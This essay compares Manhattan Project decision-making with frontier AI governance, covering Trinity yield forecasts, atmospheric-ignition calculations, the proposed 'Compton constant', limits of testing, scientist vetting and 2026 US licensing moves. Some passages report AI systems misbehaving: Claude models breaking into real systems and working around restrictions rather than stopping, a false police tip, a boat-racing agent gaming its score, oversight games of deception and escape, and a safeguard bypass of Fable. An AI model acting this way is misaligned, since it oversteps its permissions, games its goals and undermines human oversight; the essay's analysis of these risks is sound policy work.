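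This months-long delay matters more than the three-year calculation. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations can control who trains a model with a certain ability only until somebody publishes weights with the same ability, which could happen within a year at the current lag. Efficiency gains would take longer to make the threshold useless, even at Ho's tenfold rate.

Chip controls can still reach the companies that publish these models, because training them takes large clusters. A government could forbid a company under its authority to release the weights, or try to deprive a company outside its authority of chips. Once the weights are out, access to chips limits only how many copies someone can run at once. That would hold back a plan that needs a million AI agents working together, but would do little against someone who needs only a single copy to find a flaw.

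## Predicting what the finished technology will do

Controls on chips and weights are easier to design if a government knows which models will be dangerous before anyone trains or publishes them. The Manhattan Project's physicists could calculate a good deal about the atomic bomb before they tested it. AI developers can calculate much less about a new model and learn most of what it can do by testing it.

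### The yield of the first bomb

By July 1945 most of the scientists at Los Alamos expected their plutonium bomb to explode, but they disagreed about how powerful it would be. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, give the formula that links the energy of such a bomb to its plutonium:

*Y* = *M* × *E* × 18.2

Here *Y* is the energy the plutonium releases, in kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT, *M* is the mass of plutonium in kilograms, and *E* is the fraction of the plutonium that splits. The Trinity device held about 6 kilograms, which would have released about 109 kilotons if every nucleus had split. The scientists could not calculate *E* reliably, because it depended on how evenly the explosives crushed the metal and how long the chain reaction ran before the plutonium flew apart.

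On 10 July, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the physicists put the most probable yield at 4 kilotons, which would mean that less than 4 per cent of the plutonium split. They also ran a betting pool on the yield. George Kistiakowsky, who led the work on the explosives, had no confidence in the physicists' calculations and bet on about one kiloton, as he recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*. I. I. Rabi, a consultant who entered late, chose 18 kilotons because others had taken all the low numbers. Science Musings (1992) repeats several other bets from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb.

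| Guess or measurement | Kilotons |
|---|---|
| Norman Ramsey | 0, by one account |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer | 0.2 or 0.3 (accounts differ) |
| George Kistiakowsky | About 1 |
| Laboratory's estimate, 10 July | 4 |
| Hans Bethe | 8 |
| I. I. Rabi | 18 |
| Edward Teller | 45 |
| *First measurement, 1945* | *About 18* |
| *Later official figure* | *21* |
| *Los Alamos reanalysis, 2021* | *24.8, give or take 2* |

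Rabi won the betting pool on the yield of the Trinity test. The chemists had estimated the yield by comparing the fission fragments in the debris with the leftover plutonium, and their samples varied by about 20 per cent. Rabi would also win on the newest figure, which Selby and colleagues got from 13 pieces of the green glass that the explosion made out of desert sand.

The laboratory's estimate was therefore about six times too low, but the error concerned a single number whose limits the physicists knew. They also knew from theory which design needed a test. They had checked the parts of the uranium bomb separately and were confident enough to drop it on Hiroshima without a full trial. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), few of them had the same confidence in the plutonium design. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, pointed to the enormous step from theory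 and small experiments to a working device. He also feared that a dud would give the enemy plutonium.

After a single test, Oppenheimer could estimate the odds that the next bomb would underperform. *What if the Trinity test had failed?* (Wellerstein, 2020) quotes a letter written a week after the test, in which Oppenheimer put the chance of a yield below 5 kilotons at 6 per cent and below one kiloton at 2 per cent, assuming that no component malfunctioned.

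### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

On the night before the test, Fermi offered his colleagues a different bet. According to OSTI's *The Trinity Test*, a US Department of Energy history, they could wager on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Fermi was joking, but physicists had studied the question seriously.

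In 1942, Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused. The energy from that fusion might then heat the air next to it until the whole atmosphere had burned. The idea alarmed Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his view that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Bethe and Emil Konopinski soon found strong reasons why it could not happen.

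In August 1946, a year after Trinity, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a full calculation:

1. The fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy.
2. To exaggerate the gain, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse very readily when they collide. They also assumed that each fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts, about a tenth of what a splitting plutonium nucleus gives off.
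3. The main loss comes from electrons. The hot nuclei pass energy to them, they radiate it, and most of the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it.
4. The loss exceeded the gain at every temperature, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter.
5. Only a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres could reach the temperatures where the margin was thinnest. In a fireball that large, the radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off even more energy.

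They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also admitted a distant possibility that the air might burn in a more complicated way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it has, and the bomb would have to yield 20 million megatons.

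The 1946 argument is reassuring because the three physicists didn't know how readily nitrogen fuses, so they assumed a value that would make disaster more likely, and still found the outcome safe. They could do this because they knew which quantities mattered and whether increasing each one made disaster more or less likely.

### Three in a million

Their report contains no probability. The famous figure comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck. By her account, he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of destroying the world was greater than about three in a million, and the calculation then came out slightly lower.

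The physicist Adrian Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. In 2000 he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reports Bethe's answer that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that Compton did give the figure and considered a risk of about that size acceptable.

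Compton would have been accepting a three-in-a-million chance of killing about 2.3 billion people, the world's population in 1945. That corresponds to an average of about 7,000 deaths, without counting future generations. Kent compared such risks with the rules that protect the public from radiation and concluded that, even on very lenient assumptions, the chance of a global catastrophe should be no more than about one in a thousand trillion per year. He wanted society to agree on a limit before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, and people with no stake in the experiment to help judge it.

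### A "Compton constant" for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI safety, wants AI companies to calculate a similar figure. In April 2025 he and three of his students proposed the term "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying that companies "have to calculate the percentage" rather than say they feel good about it. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a number, governments would find the political will for common safety rules.

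Compton's own number has already been misquoted. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the paper that contains the proposal, gives it as three in a hundred thousand, which is ten times too high. The Guardian reported it as one in three million, which is about nine times too low.

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. They had models play four games in which one side tried to deceive or escape and the other tried to stop it. They used the results to estimate how often the supervisor would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger on a chess-style rating scale. In chess, a player with that advantage scores about ten points out of eleven. The supervisor's estimated success rate was 52 per cent in a debate game, where guessing would give 50, and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other three.

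Tegmark told The Guardian that he had found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That is close to the supervisor's failure rate in three of the games. But the researchers had assigned the models their roles, and Engels and colleagues call the games simplified. They had not yet applied the method to realistic settings, but they suggest that doing so could give an estimate of the real probability.

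They also point out that a single probability is not enough if the danger recurs. Suppose that people face a chance *p* of losing control once in every period *τ*. The time after which they are as likely as not to have lost it is

*t* = *τ* × ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 1 per cent a year, that time is 69 years. If *p* is 10 per cent, it is less than seven.

Nobody can calculate *p* the way the three physicists calculated their answer. No equation describes how a model comes to resist its operators, so a cautious researcher doesn't know which quantities to exaggerate. Engels and colleagues list expert estimates that range from negligible to high enough that losing control is the default outcome. Their games also model a kind of supervision that companies have yet to adopt. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading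 AI company using such methods in production. Companies could still publish their estimates and reasoning so that outsiders could find the weak points. But naming such an estimate after Compton could make readers think it had been calculated.

### What developers can forecast

AI developers do have one good forecasting tool, the smooth curve along which the average prediction penalty, or loss, falls as they add compute:

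loss = *a* + *b* / *C*ᵏ

*C* is the compute, and the developers find *a*, *b* and *k* by training a series of small models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes using this method to predict the finished model's loss accurately from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. The company could also predict GPT-4's score on part of a programming test. On one reasoning test, however, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

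A small fall in the loss can make a large difference to what a model can do, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a long task fails if any essential step fails. Suppose a task has 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish the task about once in 200 attempts. If its reliability at each step rises to 99 per cent, it will finish about 60 per cent of the time. Someone who counted only finished tasks would see the model go from almost no ability to succeeding more often than not.

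The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded such a jump in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). The institute built a simulated company network that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised. Both newer models compromised it in every run they completed. The conditions favoured them because the network had no active defenders, their safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, a forecaster who knew only that the older model had always failed could not have told how close success was.

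Broader trends are easier to project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to 50%. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones as the models improved. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

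That rate is about tenfold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online analysis from early 2026, found the same pace and predicted it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November. Measuring the next doubling will cost more, because someone has to write tasks that take a skilled person a week or more and pay people to attempt them.

These tasks mostly involve software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. It warns that progress may not have sped up in skills that are harder to check. Trends in time horizons are therefore a poor guide to a model's judgement or honesty.

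### Goals that nobody wrote down

Developers also can't write a model's goals into it directly. They score its behaviour, and training strengthens whatever scored well. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets reappeared and circled there, hitting them over and over, often crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored higher on average than human players. OpenAI could see the problem by watching the boat. A language model that has learned to please its graders may look exactly like one that has learned to be helpful, until it meets a situation where pleasing them and being helpful require different behaviour.

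Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that this ignorance makes AI more dangerous than the bomb. The bomb's makers understood each step from the first neutron to the explosion. In Chicago in 1942, Fermi measured the neutrons as his team added layers of graphite and uranium to the reactor, and he predicted the layer at which the chain reaction would sustain itself. AI makers understand the training procedure, but not how the billions of weights it produces give rise to the model's behaviour. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. They add that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could stop people from correcting it, so its makers would have to succeed on the first attempt.

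The bomb's makers did not fully understand every step. Shortly before the Trinity test, Bethe told a meeting at the laboratory what its scientists knew and did not know about the bomb, and the physicist Frederick Reines left feeling that they knew nothing. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked how one form of lithium in the fuel would react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

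But the scientists could trace that mistake to a particular nuclear reaction and allow for it in later designs. When a model behaves badly, its developers can retrain it, but they often can't say what caused the behaviour or whether the retraining removed the cause. Yudkowsky's contrast is therefore more accurate about explaining failures than about avoiding surprises.

### Testing in place of theory

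Engineers often use things they can't fully explain. Doctors gave patients general anaesthetics for more than a century without an agreed theory of how the drugs worked, because they could watch the effects and adjust the dose. Many AI developers defend their work in a similar way. They test each model before release, give it to a limited group, watch what happens and fix what goes wrong. A model is also far easier to test than a bomb, since its developer can run it thousands of times a day.

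The Manhattan Project relied on tests as well. Carr writes that the Trinity team rehearsed with 100 tons of ordinary explosives, laced with radioactive material to show how fallout might spread. They also kept 144 soldiers ready to evacuate nearby residents. But they relied on theory to judge whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because nobody would have survived a failed test to learn from it.

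Statistics also limit what tests can prove. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that the rate is below three in a million, the tester would need about a million trials without a failure. An AI company could run that many, but the result would apply only to situations like those in the trials. The company would learn little about a more capable successor, or about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

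Testing can also cause harm. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents with their models, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026).

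Supporters of testing can reply that the incidents revealed a fault no theory had predicted, and that the companies can now train against it. That defence is fair as long as the failures stay small enough to learn from. Gradual release also depends on failures staying that small, and it does not work at all for open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back. Testing can replace theory while models are too weak to do irreversible damage, but it can't show in advance when they will become capable of it.

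### Success by degrees

After Trinity, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew that it had succeeded. Martin and Halina contrast this with general AI, for which researchers have no agreed test. They note that scientists who study animals still argue over what would count as general intelligence in another species. The lack of a clear threshold also matters between rival states. Debris revealed the first Soviet bomb test, but an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that no comparable evidence will reveal the first superintelligence. Governments may be slow to recognise it and may disagree about whether it has arrived.

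The bomb's success was also partly a matter of degree. Wellerstein imagines a Trinity test that yielded only half a kiloton. That would have fallen short of the project's one-kiloton minimum, but the Army could still have used the weapon, and he thinks planners would probably have kept it for lesser targets. Gradual progress in AI can be an advantage, because each model gives some warning of the next, but it also makes it harder for regulators to choose a threshold. A government can partly solve this problem by testing for particular abilities, such as breaking into a protected network, without deciding whether a model counts as superintelligent.

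### One explosion and many uses

A bomb only explodes, but the same AI model can write software, tutor a child or help plan a crime. Nobody can list all of a general-purpose model's uses in advance, so nobody can test them all. Critics of non-proliferation for AI rely heavily on this difference. Martin and Halina think AI has more in common with the electrical grid than with the bomb, because the grid began in private hands, grew piecemeal and came under regulation as it spread.

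The bomb's single action had many effects, and scientists discovered some of them late. According to Atomic Archive, Joseph Hirschfelder first warned that fallout might be a real problem only about six months before the Trinity test. Until the 1980s, scientists did not seriously study nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI is more like the uncertain, spreading disruption of nuclear winter than the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. Governments had to make nuclear policy without knowing all the consequences, and they can likewise restrict a few of AI's worst uses without a full list of what it can be used for.

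### Waiting for an order

A bomb does nothing until someone sets it off, but an AI agent given a goal chooses its own steps, some of which its user may never have considered. The Modern War Institute essay observes that even the doomsday machine imagined during the Cold War was a crude object, whereas an advanced AI might have something like a will of its own. Nuclear security mostly means controlling people, while AI safety also requires controlling the system itself.

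The difference is smaller than it looks. Nuclear weapons depend on human orders partly because engineers designed them to. Klyman and Piliero describe the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and quote a former White House official who wanted an equivalent for AI. Some states have also planned for launches that rely less on orders from their leaders. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system meant to pass on the authority to launch if an attack cuts off the country's leaders. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch automatically if an enemy endangered its command system.

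People also decide what an AI agent can access. A model without an internet connection cannot enter anyone's network, and the agents in the September incidents had a connection only because of a mistake. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

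But Perimeter is supposed to act under conditions its designers chose, while an agent can do things nobody planned for. Cutting off the agent's access also helps only if someone notices the problem in time. In one of the October cases, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, October 2026), the police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the incident.

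## Barring companies and individuals within one country

Even if a government cannot calculate which AI models will be dangerous, it can decide whom it trusts to build them. The Manhattan Project made that decision about individual scientists and a few large firms, and after the war Congress wrote the practice into law. The United States has no comparable law for AI, but in June 2026 its government began deciding case by case who could use the most capable new models.

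### Vetting the scientists

Foreign scientists worried the Army most, although the project depended on them. In August 1940 Army intelligence advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work, describing Fermi as a Fascist and Szilard as pro-German. Fermi had left Italy after its racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. Szilard, who was Jewish, had spent a year warning Washington about a German bomb. Both men joined the project anyway. In October 1942 Groves drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson would not sign it.

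The vetting also missed the spies who mattered. The Americans accepted Fuchs's British clearance without investigating him themselves, and Hall was a native New Yorker.

Screening for something rare always produces errors of this kind. Suppose that 5 out of 10,000 applicants are spies, and that investigators catch four of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of everyone else. They will turn away about 200 loyal applicants and still let one spy in. Losing 200 physicists in 1943, or 200 leading AI researchers now, could set a project back badly, while losing 200 clerks would hardly matter.

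### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer's wife, brother and former fiancée had all belonged to the Communist Party, and he had given money to causes it supported. Army security officers did not want to clear him. On 20 July 1943, when he was already running Los Alamos, Groves ordered them to clear him regardless of what they knew about him, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". A few weeks later Oppenheimer told security officers that someone had been seeking information for the Soviet Union. He had refused to help, but he gave a partly false account to protect a friend, and Groves kept him on.

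After the war Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. By 1953 he had powerful enemies, including the commission's new chairman, Lewis Strauss, and that December the commission suspended his security clearance. A three-member board heard the case the following spring, found him loyal, and still voted two to one against restoring it. The commissioners agreed by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Henry Smyth, who had written the official history of the Manhattan Project, cast the only vote for Oppenheimer. In 2022 the Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

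The government had known most of the facts about Oppenheimer's friends and family since 1943, when Groves cleared him. By 1954, when it revoked his clearance, it no longer needed him, and he had given advice that officials disliked. Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the law in force by then. Both decisions depended on Oppenheimer's usefulness as well as the risk he posed, and the second showed other government scientists that they could lose their clearances for giving unwelcome advice.

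### Firms that built the bomb without owning it

Groves needed companies that could build and run enormous plants, and for plutonium he wanted the chemical firm DuPont. Its directors hesitated because critics had accused the company of profiteering in the First World War. They agreed to do the work at cost plus a fee of one dollar. DuPont would keep no patents and leave the atomic business after the war, and the government would cover any losses. DuPont built the Hanford reactors and ran them until General Electric took over in 1946. Other contractors earned ordinary fees, but the government owned the main plants and everything they produced.

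No law stopped other firms from building a bomb in 1942. Groves did not need one, because the Army was buying up the uranium, the government decided who got scarce materials in wartime, and nobody else would have paid for a plant like Oak Ridge.

### From public monopoly to private licences

Congress made the state's position permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Besides creating Restricted Data and cutting Britain off from American work, the Act gave the new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it. Private firms could work only as its contractors. James Newman and Byron Miller, two lawyers who helped draft the Act, called the result an island of socialism in a free-enterprise economy.

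The monopoly lasted eight years. By 1954 the Eisenhower administration wanted private money for nuclear power, and a new Atomic Energy Act let companies build and own reactors if the commission licensed them. The Act barred foreign-owned companies from holding these licences. The government never licensed anyone to make bombs for themselves. It also kept owning the reactor fuel, which it leased to operators, until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

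Few companies came forward at first, because a single accident could have bankrupted them. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act capped their liability and promised up to $500 million of public money on top of their insurance. The commission also had the conflicting duties of promoting and regulating nuclear power, which Congress split between two agencies in 1974.

Licensing worked in 1954 partly because the state was opening a field it had closed to private companies. No company had a reactor business to lose, so each accepted inspection as a condition of entry. Licensing AI would require companies with millions of customers to get permission for what they already do. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 could also rely on the distinction between reactor fuel and bomb material, and AI has no comparable distinction.

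### Degrees of control over AI companies

| Form of control | Who is shut out | Legal power behind it | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Nobody | None, apart from ordinary law against deceiving customers | Promises of 2023; accord of September 2026 |
| Tests before release | Nobody, though customers wait | None if voluntary, a statute if compulsory | Executive Order 14409 |
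| Licensing | Anyone without a permit | A statute, or export law where foreigners are concerned | Reactors since 1954; two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| State shareholding | Nobody, but the state may gain a veto | A bargain over grants or permits | Intel and U.S. Steel, 2025 |
| Nationalisation | Private owners, and all rivals if the state keeps a monopoly | An act of Congress, with compensation | Fissile material, 1946 |

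Voluntary promises are the oldest of these restraints on AI. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, seven developers promised the Biden administration in July 2023 to test their models before release and to have outsiders do some of the testing.

The American government has recently begun taking shares in companies. In August 2025 it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that Intel was already due to receive. A few weeks earlier it had let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel only in return for a "golden share", which gives the president a veto over closing or moving certain plants. A golden share costs the state almost nothing, but to get one the state has to control something the company wants. A government that profits from a company's growth also has a reason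 to regulate it gently, much as the old Atomic Energy Commission did with reactors.

### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

Until the spring of 2026 the Trump administration opposed rules for frontier models. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software, and officials began drafting an executive order. President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", he told reporters, and PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes him as saying he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a milder version without ceremony on 2 June. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, notes that the signed version allowed 30 days for government review, down from 90.

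Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before they release it. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer that refuses breaks no law.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power. It sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access without a licence to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public that week. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched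 both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about the danger. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, says a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic says a tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Outsiders cannot tell who is right because neither side has published the full evidence.

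On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos ban, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. That day OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* quotes OpenAI's objection that this should not "become the long-term default". The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in early July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a shift of power from the companies to the government.

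In 1940 Army intelligence tried to keep Fermi and Szilard off secret work, before anyone knew how much the bomb project would need them. The June letter repeated that mistake for two weeks. Rozenshtein pointed out that the letter could lock out some of the researchers who would have to repair the safeguards. It also threatened a large part of the workforce. The think tank MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker found that among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had earned their first degrees in China than in the United States.

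### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on export-control law, which lets officials tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence. The government had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. It is difficult to apply here because it is unclear what Anthropic's customers had received.

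They did not receive the weights, which stayed on the company's servers. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer containing instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology, but the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answer. The remaining argument is that using a model is itself an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export. Commerce also invoked a rule about military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner.

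The government could answer that access to a model gradually gives away its technology, because a rival can copy the model by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from a program to its source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model an export.

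Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Congress could settle the question by passing a law. In January the House passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. But even a legally valid export rule would let the government control only what foreigners receive. Commerce's restriction stopped Americans from using Fable because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users, and a company that checked passports could have kept its American customers.

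### Unpublished rules

The order also told officials to write a framework for the voluntary reviews. They presented it to the leading companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues at greater length that several steps together created it. Every developer could see from the export letter what could follow a refusal, and OpenAI's "voluntary" delay came two weeks later.

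Conner's think tank is Democratic, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June post by a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes the same complaint. It adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. When officials wanted to hold back a company's model in the summer of 2026, the company had to negotiate, whereas a company applying to run a reactor could read the commission's rules, ask for a hearing and appeal to a court.

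Small developers have a further grievance, because a start-up cannot design a model to meet a standard it has not seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those at the August meeting and reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

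The framework makes one concession to small firms. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that cheaper open models would be exempt. This spares them a burden they could not easily carry. But developers can never withdraw an open model, so the exemption is tolerable only while these models stay well behind the frontier.

### The September accord

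On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties and does not bar anyone from the industry.

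Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws, so it does not rule out stricter measures.

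Companies that sign the accord promise to police themselves, but they still have to reckon with officials who switched off a competitor's product by letter in June. Developers are therefore much more constrained than the accord's wording suggests, and they cannot know how much more until they have a model to release.

Legislators have moved more slowly. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have set up an office to oversee frontier models, chips and cloud computing. The current FRONTIER Act is milder. It would require large developers to register, publish their safety rules and pay for a yearly independent audit, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Registration shows the government who is building a frontier model but does not let it refuse anyone permission. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal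 Framework* finds that modest state bills, which mostly wrote existing company practice into law, passed while stricter ones failed. ARI, an advocacy group, observes that no American law requires a developer's precautions to be good enough for the risks.

### Anthropic's proposal to block some releases

Two days before the export letter, Amodei called for a law that would let the government stop dangerous releases. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A developer would fall under the law if it met two conditions:

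- it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

The law would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of research that could make those dangers worse. Developers would test for each, publish the results and let an independent evaluator check them. A government agency could act if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models, or in extreme cases limits on models already in use.

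Anthropic suggests several ways to restrain the agency. Officials might have to ask a court for each penalty. They might also be forbidden to act on their own judgement of the risk, so that a minister who disliked a company could not act against it unless an evaluator had made an adverse finding or the company had broken a rule. Either restraint would have prevented the June letter in the form it took.

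This is weaker than a reactor licence. Under the 1954 Act, nobody could start building a reactor until the commission agreed, whereas here a developer could train and release a model unless the agency found a violation. The system would also depend heavily on evaluators whom the companies choose. Anthropic admits that developers might look for lenient ones, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best at random in important cases.

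Critics see self-interest in Anthropic's plan. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the plan to drug companies designing the approval process for the generic medicines that would undercut them. The size thresholds partly address this criticism, since they would exempt start-ups. But they don't help a large company that publishes its weights, because an agency could not restrict its models after release. The rule would therefore weigh more heavily on a developer such as Meta if it published its best models, even if the drafters favoured no one.

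The thresholds could also exempt a firm that has little revenue but trains efficiently enough to build a dangerous model. Anthropic recognises that the compute needed for such a model may fall and suggests adding a test of what a model can do.

More important, Anthropic's plan, the executive order and the export letter all concern who may use a finished model. None of them would routinely stop a company from training a model, keeping it and using it for its own research. The 1946 Act, by contrast, forbade private firms even to own fissile material. Blocking a model's release deals with much of the danger that criminals will get hold of it, but a company could lose control of a model internally before any release rule applied.

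### When a builder objects to the use

A government and a company can also disagree about how a model may be used. Early in 2026, Anthropic wanted assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work. It did so under procurement law, which Congress wrote with sabotage and foreign interference in mind.

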